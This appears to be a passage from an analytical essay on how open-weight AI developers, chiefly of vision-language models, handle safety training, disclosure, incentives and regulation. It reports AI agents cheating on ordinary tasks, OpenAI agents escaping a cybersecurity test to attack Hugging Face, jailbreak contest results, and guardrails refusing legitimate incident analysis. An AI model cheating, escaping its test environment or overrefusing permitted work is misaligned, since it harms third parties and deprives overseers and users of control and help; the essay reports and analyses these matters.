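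Qwen3-VL is weaker when it has to weigh a picture and a request together. Extra training by Deng and colleagues raised the 4-billion-parameter version's joint success on SIUO and HoliSafe by almost ten points. Qwen3-VL may have learned to recognise openly harmful requests in an unreported safety stage, but it evidently could still improve a lot on requests that have to be judged together with a picture.

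InternVL2.5-8B, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, had a more serious problem. It mishandled nearly all of MSSBench's dangerous situations before Ding and colleagues retrained it. It also refused far fewer of MOSSBench's harmless requests than Qwen3-VL did, so it seems to have been generally less inclined to refuse. These results don't cover the later generation presented in *InternVL3.5* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which needs its own tests.

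On StrongREJECT and FORTRESS, Kimi K2.5 did much better with openly harmful requests than with disguised ones. This would be expected if it had copied refusals of obvious requests and had little further training, but it would also fit a small safety stage that Moonshot didn't report. Inkling resisted the disguised requests much better, although Thinking Machines published hardly more about its safety training than Moonshot did, so how much a developer writes about safety training is a poor substitute for testing the model. K2.5's scores come from text prompts and can't establish how it responds to harmful requests with pictures.

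## What the releases share and the incentives behind them

All the companies discussed so far probably did some safety training, because their models refuse many harmful requests. They differ more in what they have published about it.

| Developer and model | Safety training | Figures published | What the developer hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Phi | Reported for each generation | The most detailed, but fewer in 2026 | Copilot |
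| Google, Gemma 3 and 4 | Reported | Almost none | Gemini |
| Meta, Llama and Muse Spark Open | Reported | Few | Meta AI |
| Thinking Machines, Inkling | "Mitigations", not described | Scores on written prompts | A fine-tuning service |
| Moonshot, Kimi K2.5 | Reported only for the earlier Kimi K2 | None | The Kimi chatbot |
| Alibaba, Qwen3-VL | Only a data filter reported | None | The Qwen chatbot |
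| University researchers, LLaVA | None | None | A research demo |

A developer's size explains part of the pattern. Microsoft credited 31 people with the safety work on Phi-3, a number few university groups could match. But Alibaba is much larger than Thinking Machines and reports less. Running a public chatbot doesn't lead to disclosure either, since Alibaba and Moonshot both have one.

Differences in reporting match the companies' countries more closely, because the two Chinese companies published the least about these models. Six companies are too few to establish a rule, though, and Chinese developers do some testing that they don't describe in model reports. Z.ai, which develops the GLM models, said in a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) that it had worked with a state-linked Chinese academy on evaluations of "general safety issues".

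A developer's country is a poor guide to how its models behave. Arena, the company behind the Chatbot Arena rankings, tested 15 open-weight models in December 2026. According to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, Arena picked 735 requests about hacking, fraud and invasion of privacy from 180,000 real conversations. It gave each model every request five times, with tools to carry it out in a sandbox cut off from the internet. The models complied in about 15% of runs on average. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small had the lowest rate, 3.6%. Chinese companies made both the model with the second-lowest rate, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro (8.4%), and the one with the highest, MiniMax's M3.1 Flash (44.2%).

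M3.1 Flash complied with 68.3% of the requests at least once in five runs. If every run had an independent 44.2% chance of compliance, that figure would have been $1 - 0.558^5 \approx 95\%$. Instead, the model never complied with nearly a third of the requests, and complied with the rest in about 65% of runs on average ($44.2/68.3$). This uneven pattern looks more like gaps in what its training covered than random lapses.

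Several incentives could lead a developer to leave such gaps. None of the developers above has said that it did less safety training to save money or climb a ranking, so linking these incentives to a particular company's choices is an inference unless the company has explained those choices.

### Capability rankings

One common explanation is that users choose models by their place in capability rankings, so developers focus on improving their rank. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the nine tests in the firm's main index, which cover office work, coding, science and general knowledge. None of them measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, so adding safety examples to the training data could not raise a model's rank the way adding coding problems could. Alibaba reported 66 visual tests and no safety score for Qwen3-VL, which fits this explanation but doesn't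 prove it.

Adoption follows the rankings only loosely. Many people downloaded Gemma 4 31B although several open models ranked above it, probably in part because those models were too large for most people to run at home. When Thinking Machines launched Inkling, it said that the model was not the strongest available and promoted it as a base for customisation.

Safety training also need not lower a model's ranking. Mixing VLGuard into LLaVA's training data left the model's scores on image questions about the same, and most of the large losses in other experiments came from training on refusals alone. Rankings probably discourage safety training more because developers have limited time and attention than because the training lowers scores.

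The rankings have also begun to change. On 1 December 2026 Artificial Analysis launched a separate safety index, described in its *Toward a safer future* (2026). The index combines four public tests with one of the firm's own, which checks whether models still refuse when someone uses common tricks. The score counts both refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones, with more weight on the refusals.

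The choice of weighting can decide which model scores higher overall. In Thinking Machines' own comparison on FORTRESS, Claude Fable 5 scored 96.0% on the harmful half and 55.1% on the benign half, while Inkling scored 78.0% and 95.9%. Inkling leads by 84.0 to 82.4 if the harmful half counts for two-thirds of the total, but Claude leads by 85.8 to 82.5 if it counts for three-quarters.

For its index, Artificial Analysis runs open-weight models locally, without safety classifiers, so a developer can't improve a model's score by recommending a guard model. This gives developers a reason to put safeguards into the weights. The index is too new for anyone to know whether customers will pay attention to it.

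### Users dislike refusals

The evidence that users dislike refusals is fairly good. Participants in an experiment in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) rated refusals even lower than answers the AI had made up. Explaining the refusals helped a lot. Average satisfaction was 3.21 for people who met a few explained refusals and 3.38 for people who met none. These refusals may not have been about safety, and people may react differently when a model refuses because of what they asked for.

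*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) addresses the question more directly, because it varied how a model responded to requests with harmless or harmful motives. People reacted worst to flat refusals and least negatively to partial answers, which leave out the dangerous part. The type of response accounted for about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found the response, while the user's motive accounted for almost none. If raters like these supplied a model's preference data, they would reward it for answering almost regardless of the user's motive.

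Meta came closest to naming user annoyance as a motive when it said it had made Llama 4 less "preachy". This supports the claim that developers respond to complaints, but Meta was referring to needless refusals, and reducing those is part of good safety training.

Thinking Machines faced this complaint publicly after it released Inkling and ranked 20th of 22 labs on SpeechMap. An independent developer built SpeechMap and called it a "free speech score". It compares how models handle sensitive and controversial subjects, including political criticism, civil rights and protest, according to dev.ua's *Developer creates test to “assess freedom of speech” in AI chatbots*. AI judges decide whether each model really answered. xAI's Grok once ranked as the most permissive model, complying with more than 96.2% of requests, according to Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company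 Behind Grok*.

A low rank on SpeechMap therefore means that a model often declines or evades disputed political questions. Such a model may still handle harmless requests well, as Inkling did on the benign FORTRESS prompts, and a high-ranking model may still refuse to help with a poisoning. SpeechMap doesn't measure how users react, so Inkling's rank is evidence of possible reputational harm but not of lost customers. A developer that cared about both results could train a model to discuss contested policies freely and still refuse to help with weapons or fraud.

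### The cost of safety data and red-teaming

VLGuard showed that a small set of image safety data can be assembled with few resources, but some material is much harder to obtain. Images of child sexual abuse are illegal to possess in most countries, so a developer can't simply collect examples to train on.

Finding new failures costs more because it takes skilled people. In October 2026, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, offered $300,000 in prizes for ways to jailbreak leading companies' models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). The contest covered several companies' models, so the sum gives only a rough idea of what one developer might spend.

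The sum can be compared with the cost of training a model. A common approximation for the number of calculations in a training run is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of active parameters and $D$ the number of tokens in the training data. Inkling has 41 billion active parameters and trained on 45 trillion tokens, according to Constantin (2026), in *Thinking Machines Inkling*, so

$$C \approx 6 \times (41 \times 10^{9}) \times (45 \times 10^{12}) \approx 1.1 \times 10^{25}$$

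If a GPU does $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful calculations a second and costs $2 an hour, Inkling's training run would take about 7.7 million GPU-hours and cost about $15 million, before salaries and failed experiments. LLaVA-1.5's training took 192 GPU-hours, which would cost about $400 at the same price, not counting the training of the models it was built on. A $300,000 contest would add 2% to the cost of Inkling's training run but would cost almost 800 times as much as LLaVA-1.5's.

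Cost could therefore explain why a university group skips red-teaming, but it is a weak explanation for Alibaba or Moonshot. Large developers may still lack time and specialists. Small developers can also reuse public datasets, although the experiments with VLGuard and SPA-VL had uneven results.

Outside testing before release depends on companies volunteering access, so money alone doesn't remove its limits. An interviewee in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) linked short testing windows and limited access to the need to stay on the companies' "good side". After a developer publishes the weights, anyone can test the model without permission, which gives the developer some free testing, but by then it can no longer recall the model.

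### Who bears the harm

A company that runs its own service bears some of the consequences when people use it to cause harm. In early January 2026, users of xAI's Grok were asking for sexualised or "nudified" images nearly 6,700 times an hour, according to Common Sense Media (2026). Several governments opened investigations, and some banned the service. A similar image made with a downloaded model on a private computer would be much harder to trace to the model's developer.

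Economists call harm that falls on outsiders an externality, and it could lead a company to skip safety training that is worth far more to society than it costs. Suppose that a round of training costs $1 million and would prevent $20 million of harm. A company that expects to bear 20% of the harm, through fines, lawsuits and lost customers, would save $4 million and do the training. A company that expects to bear 2% would save only $400,000 and, on cost alone, would skip it.

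There is little direct evidence that developers reason this way. Grok shows that hosting a product isn't enough to make a company cautious, and Meta did extra safety training for Muse Spark Open because it expected other people to run the model without Meta's guardrails. Blame for open models may also be spread across too many developers to affect any one of them. For instance, the CBS News headline *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* names no company.

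Further fine-tuning can remove safety training from a downloaded model. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* explains how the company planned for this by testing harmfully fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss before releasing it. Safety training is still worth doing because most people use a model without modifying it.

Developers also expect deployers to add protections. Meta and Thinking Machines both recommend Llama Guard, and *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) quotes Meta describing its approach as putting developers "in the driver seat". This division of labor can work for a bank with a security team, but it works badly if a small deployer assumes the model is already safe while the model's developer assumes the deployer will add a filter. A person running a model at home has little reason to add one.

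Chang and colleagues at Cisco, which sells AI security products, attacked eight open-weight models with multi-turn conversations. The attacks succeeded between 26% and 93% of the time, depending on the model, far more often than single prompts did. The researchers attribute part of this spread to the labs' priorities, contrasting Google's emphasis on safety with a greater focus on capability in models such as Llama 3.3 and Qwen3. They inferred this from the results and the companies' public statements, without interviewing the developers.

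### Commercial reasons to do safety training

Demand from business customers is probably the strongest commercial incentive for safety training. NVIDIA and Microsoft helped Artificial Analysis draw up a list of the risks models pose to companies, to accompany its safety index, and another 24 organisations supported the launch. The index began with the harms these partners considered most serious. But many of the partners sell models, training data or security services, so they are not a representative sample of customers.

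In July 2026 the cloud company Ubicloud paid for a safety study of three open models, DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6 and Nemotron 3 Ultra. Ubicloud noted that leading closed models come with detailed safety reports. A hosting company would probably not buy such a study unless it expected customers to care about safety, though that too is an inference. According to Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the open models matched a leading closed model on standard safety benchmarks. Ubicloud has an interest in that result, but it is plausible because tests with openly harmful questions no longer distinguish between current models.

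A company with a famous brand also has more to lose from a scandal. A scandal about Gemma would hurt Google's reputation, and groups such as the Future of Life Institute publicly grade companies, most recently in the *AI Safety Index* (2026). Google, Microsoft and Meta all report safety training, which fits this explanation, but Alibaba also has well-known consumer products and reports almost none for Qwen3-VL.

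Existing safety resources may be at least as important an explanation. A company that runs a consumer service already has a written policy, a red team and safety data, so safety training for one more model costs less. Microsoft and Google reused company-wide safety standards or tests for their open models, while Thinking Machines, which had no consumer chatbot whose safety work it could reuse, brought in outside testers.

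### What European law asks of open models

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026. Any company that offers such a model in the EU must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. It must also write technical documentation for regulators and the companies that build on the model, unless it releases the model under a free and open-source licence. These basic duties do not require a model to refuse harmful requests.

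Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence that limits who may use a model, or for what, doesn't count as open source. Muse Spark Open's licence bans military uses and requires large hosting companies to make a separate agreement, so Meta probably can't rely on the open-source exemption.

The law requires safety testing only for models that pose "systemic risk", and the open-source exemption does not apply to them. It presumes such a risk when training used more than $10^{25}$ calculations. By the approximation above, Inkling would be just over this threshold at $1.1 \times 10^{25}$. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, which Google trained on about 14 trillion tokens, comes to $2.3 \times 10^{24}$, less than a quarter of the threshold. Most small models that people can run at home are therefore outside these rules, unless the Commission designates one individually.

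A developer above the threshold must notify the Commission, test the model with adversarial attacks, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply. Its safety chapter covers mainly four risks: chemical, biological and similar weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and large-scale manipulation. The chapter lists training a model to refuse as one possible measure, and under it safety measures should withstand attacks such as jailbreaks and hostile fine-tuning. No known method of refusal training clearly meets that standard once the model's weights are public.

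Google and Microsoft signed the code, while Meta declined in July 2025. A company that refuses to sign must still comply with the law and show in some other way that it does. Even full compliance would be little evidence of how a model handles most everyday harms.

### What Chinese law asks

China's main rules on generative AI, the interim measures that took effect in August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They expressly exclude companies and institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. That wording covers Moonshot's chatbot but does not clearly cover posting weights for download.

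Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. A technical document from February 2024, which became the basis of a national standard, requires a company to have at least 500 test questions that its service should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The service must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second.

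The second target is unusual because it makes over-refusal a compliance problem. Both targets apply to the service, so a filter outside the weights can be enough to meet them. The 2024 document also instructed companies that build on someone else's model to choose a registered one. A developer that wants Chinese companies to build public services on its model may therefore have some reason to put content controls into the weights.

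The prohibited content is partly political, and this seems to have affected the models. In 2025, the Future of Free Speech, a research group, sent more than 500 prompts on disputed subjects to models from eight companies. Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 were the most restrictive. Models from Meta and Mistral, which also publish weights, were among the most willing to answer, so open release doesn't explain the restriction. Chinese law thus explains political refusals better than other refusals.

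### The December 2026 tracker

It is harder to say whether these pressures leave open models less safe than closed ones. Gray Swan published new evidence on 1 December 2026 in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. The tracker covers 78 models with 17 benchmarks, and the company keeps the benchmark questions private so that developers can't train on them.

The site also reports a red-teaming contest from November, in which 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to anonymous models. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open vision-language model from NVIDIA, was the easiest of the 24 ranked models to break, and 11.4% of attempts on it succeeded. OpenAI's closed GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest, at 0.3%. If the attempts were independent, ten tries would break Nemotron about 70% of the time and GPT-6.1 Terra about 3% of the time.

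News reports oversimplified the tracker's results by presenting them as a defeat for open models. The headline of Whitehead (2026), *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, described these models as "faring worst". On a test of how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, the four open-weight models cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of cases, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). All four did worse than the best closed models, but two closed models cheated more often than any of them: xAI's Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%).

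Cheating on a task is also a different failure from answering a harmful request. In tests that do involve harmful requests, a closed model may have separate filters, so a difference between open and closed models may not come from training. None of these figures separates requests with pictures from text-only requests.

Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it sells private evaluations to AI developers. Gray Swan's *Latest News* lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of its platform. The company is developing more benchmarks with NVIDIA, whose model did worst in the contest, so the results don't simply favor its partners.

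Closed models also vary widely in other safety tests. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safety group FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, whereas an attacker could defeat those of Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300. The best closed models are clearly better protected than the open ones tested so far, but a closed model from an average developer may not be.

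### Should a customisable model have only light safety training?

Some developers and users would call light safety training sensible. The developer of an open model can't know whether a hospital, a novelist or a security company will use it, and each needs a different line between acceptable and harmful answers. On this view, the developer should supply a capable model and let each deployer set the limits.

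An incident in July 2026 strengthens this argument. OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, it ran into the guardrails of leading US models and turned to the open-weight GLM 5.2, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Hugging Face probably triggered the guardrails because its questions about the attack looked much like an attacker's.

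Refusals built into a model can also spread to every product that other companies make with it. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, warned in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) that apps built on many major models could unintentionally pass on limits that reflect some governments' attempts to silence their critics. The companies building these apps may never notice the limits.

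Critics reply that most deployers don't customise refusals, so their users get whatever refusal behaviour the developer trained into the model. Adding safeguards takes data and expertise that a small company may not have, while a security firm that needs fewer refusals usually has the skill to remove them. Releasing the stricter model therefore leaves the customising to the deployers best able to do it. A developer can also publish two versions, as Google does with Gemma, whose pre-trained models have no refusal training, for anyone who wants to set their own limits.

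The critics' argument becomes more urgent as open models improve. Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open model is about half a year behind closed models in hacking ability. A developer that leaves safety limits to others therefore releases abilities that closed developers were still restricting a few months earlier.

Much of the disagreement arises because people have different refusals in mind. The Oversight Board's evidence concerns political speech, where a worldwide default is hard to justify, and Hugging Face needed help with a subject that has both legitimate and criminal uses. Neither case justifies releasing a model that will help someone poison a neighbour or sexually exploit a child. Artificial Analysis made a similar distinction when it limited its first index to harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate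 use.

Firm refusals of such requests don't have to make a model less useful, which weakens the case for light training. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, did well on both halves of FORTRESS. It is a closed model and the prompts were in text, so open developers still have to show that they can do the same with pictures. Even so, customisability is a good reason to leave out refusals only on disputed subjects.
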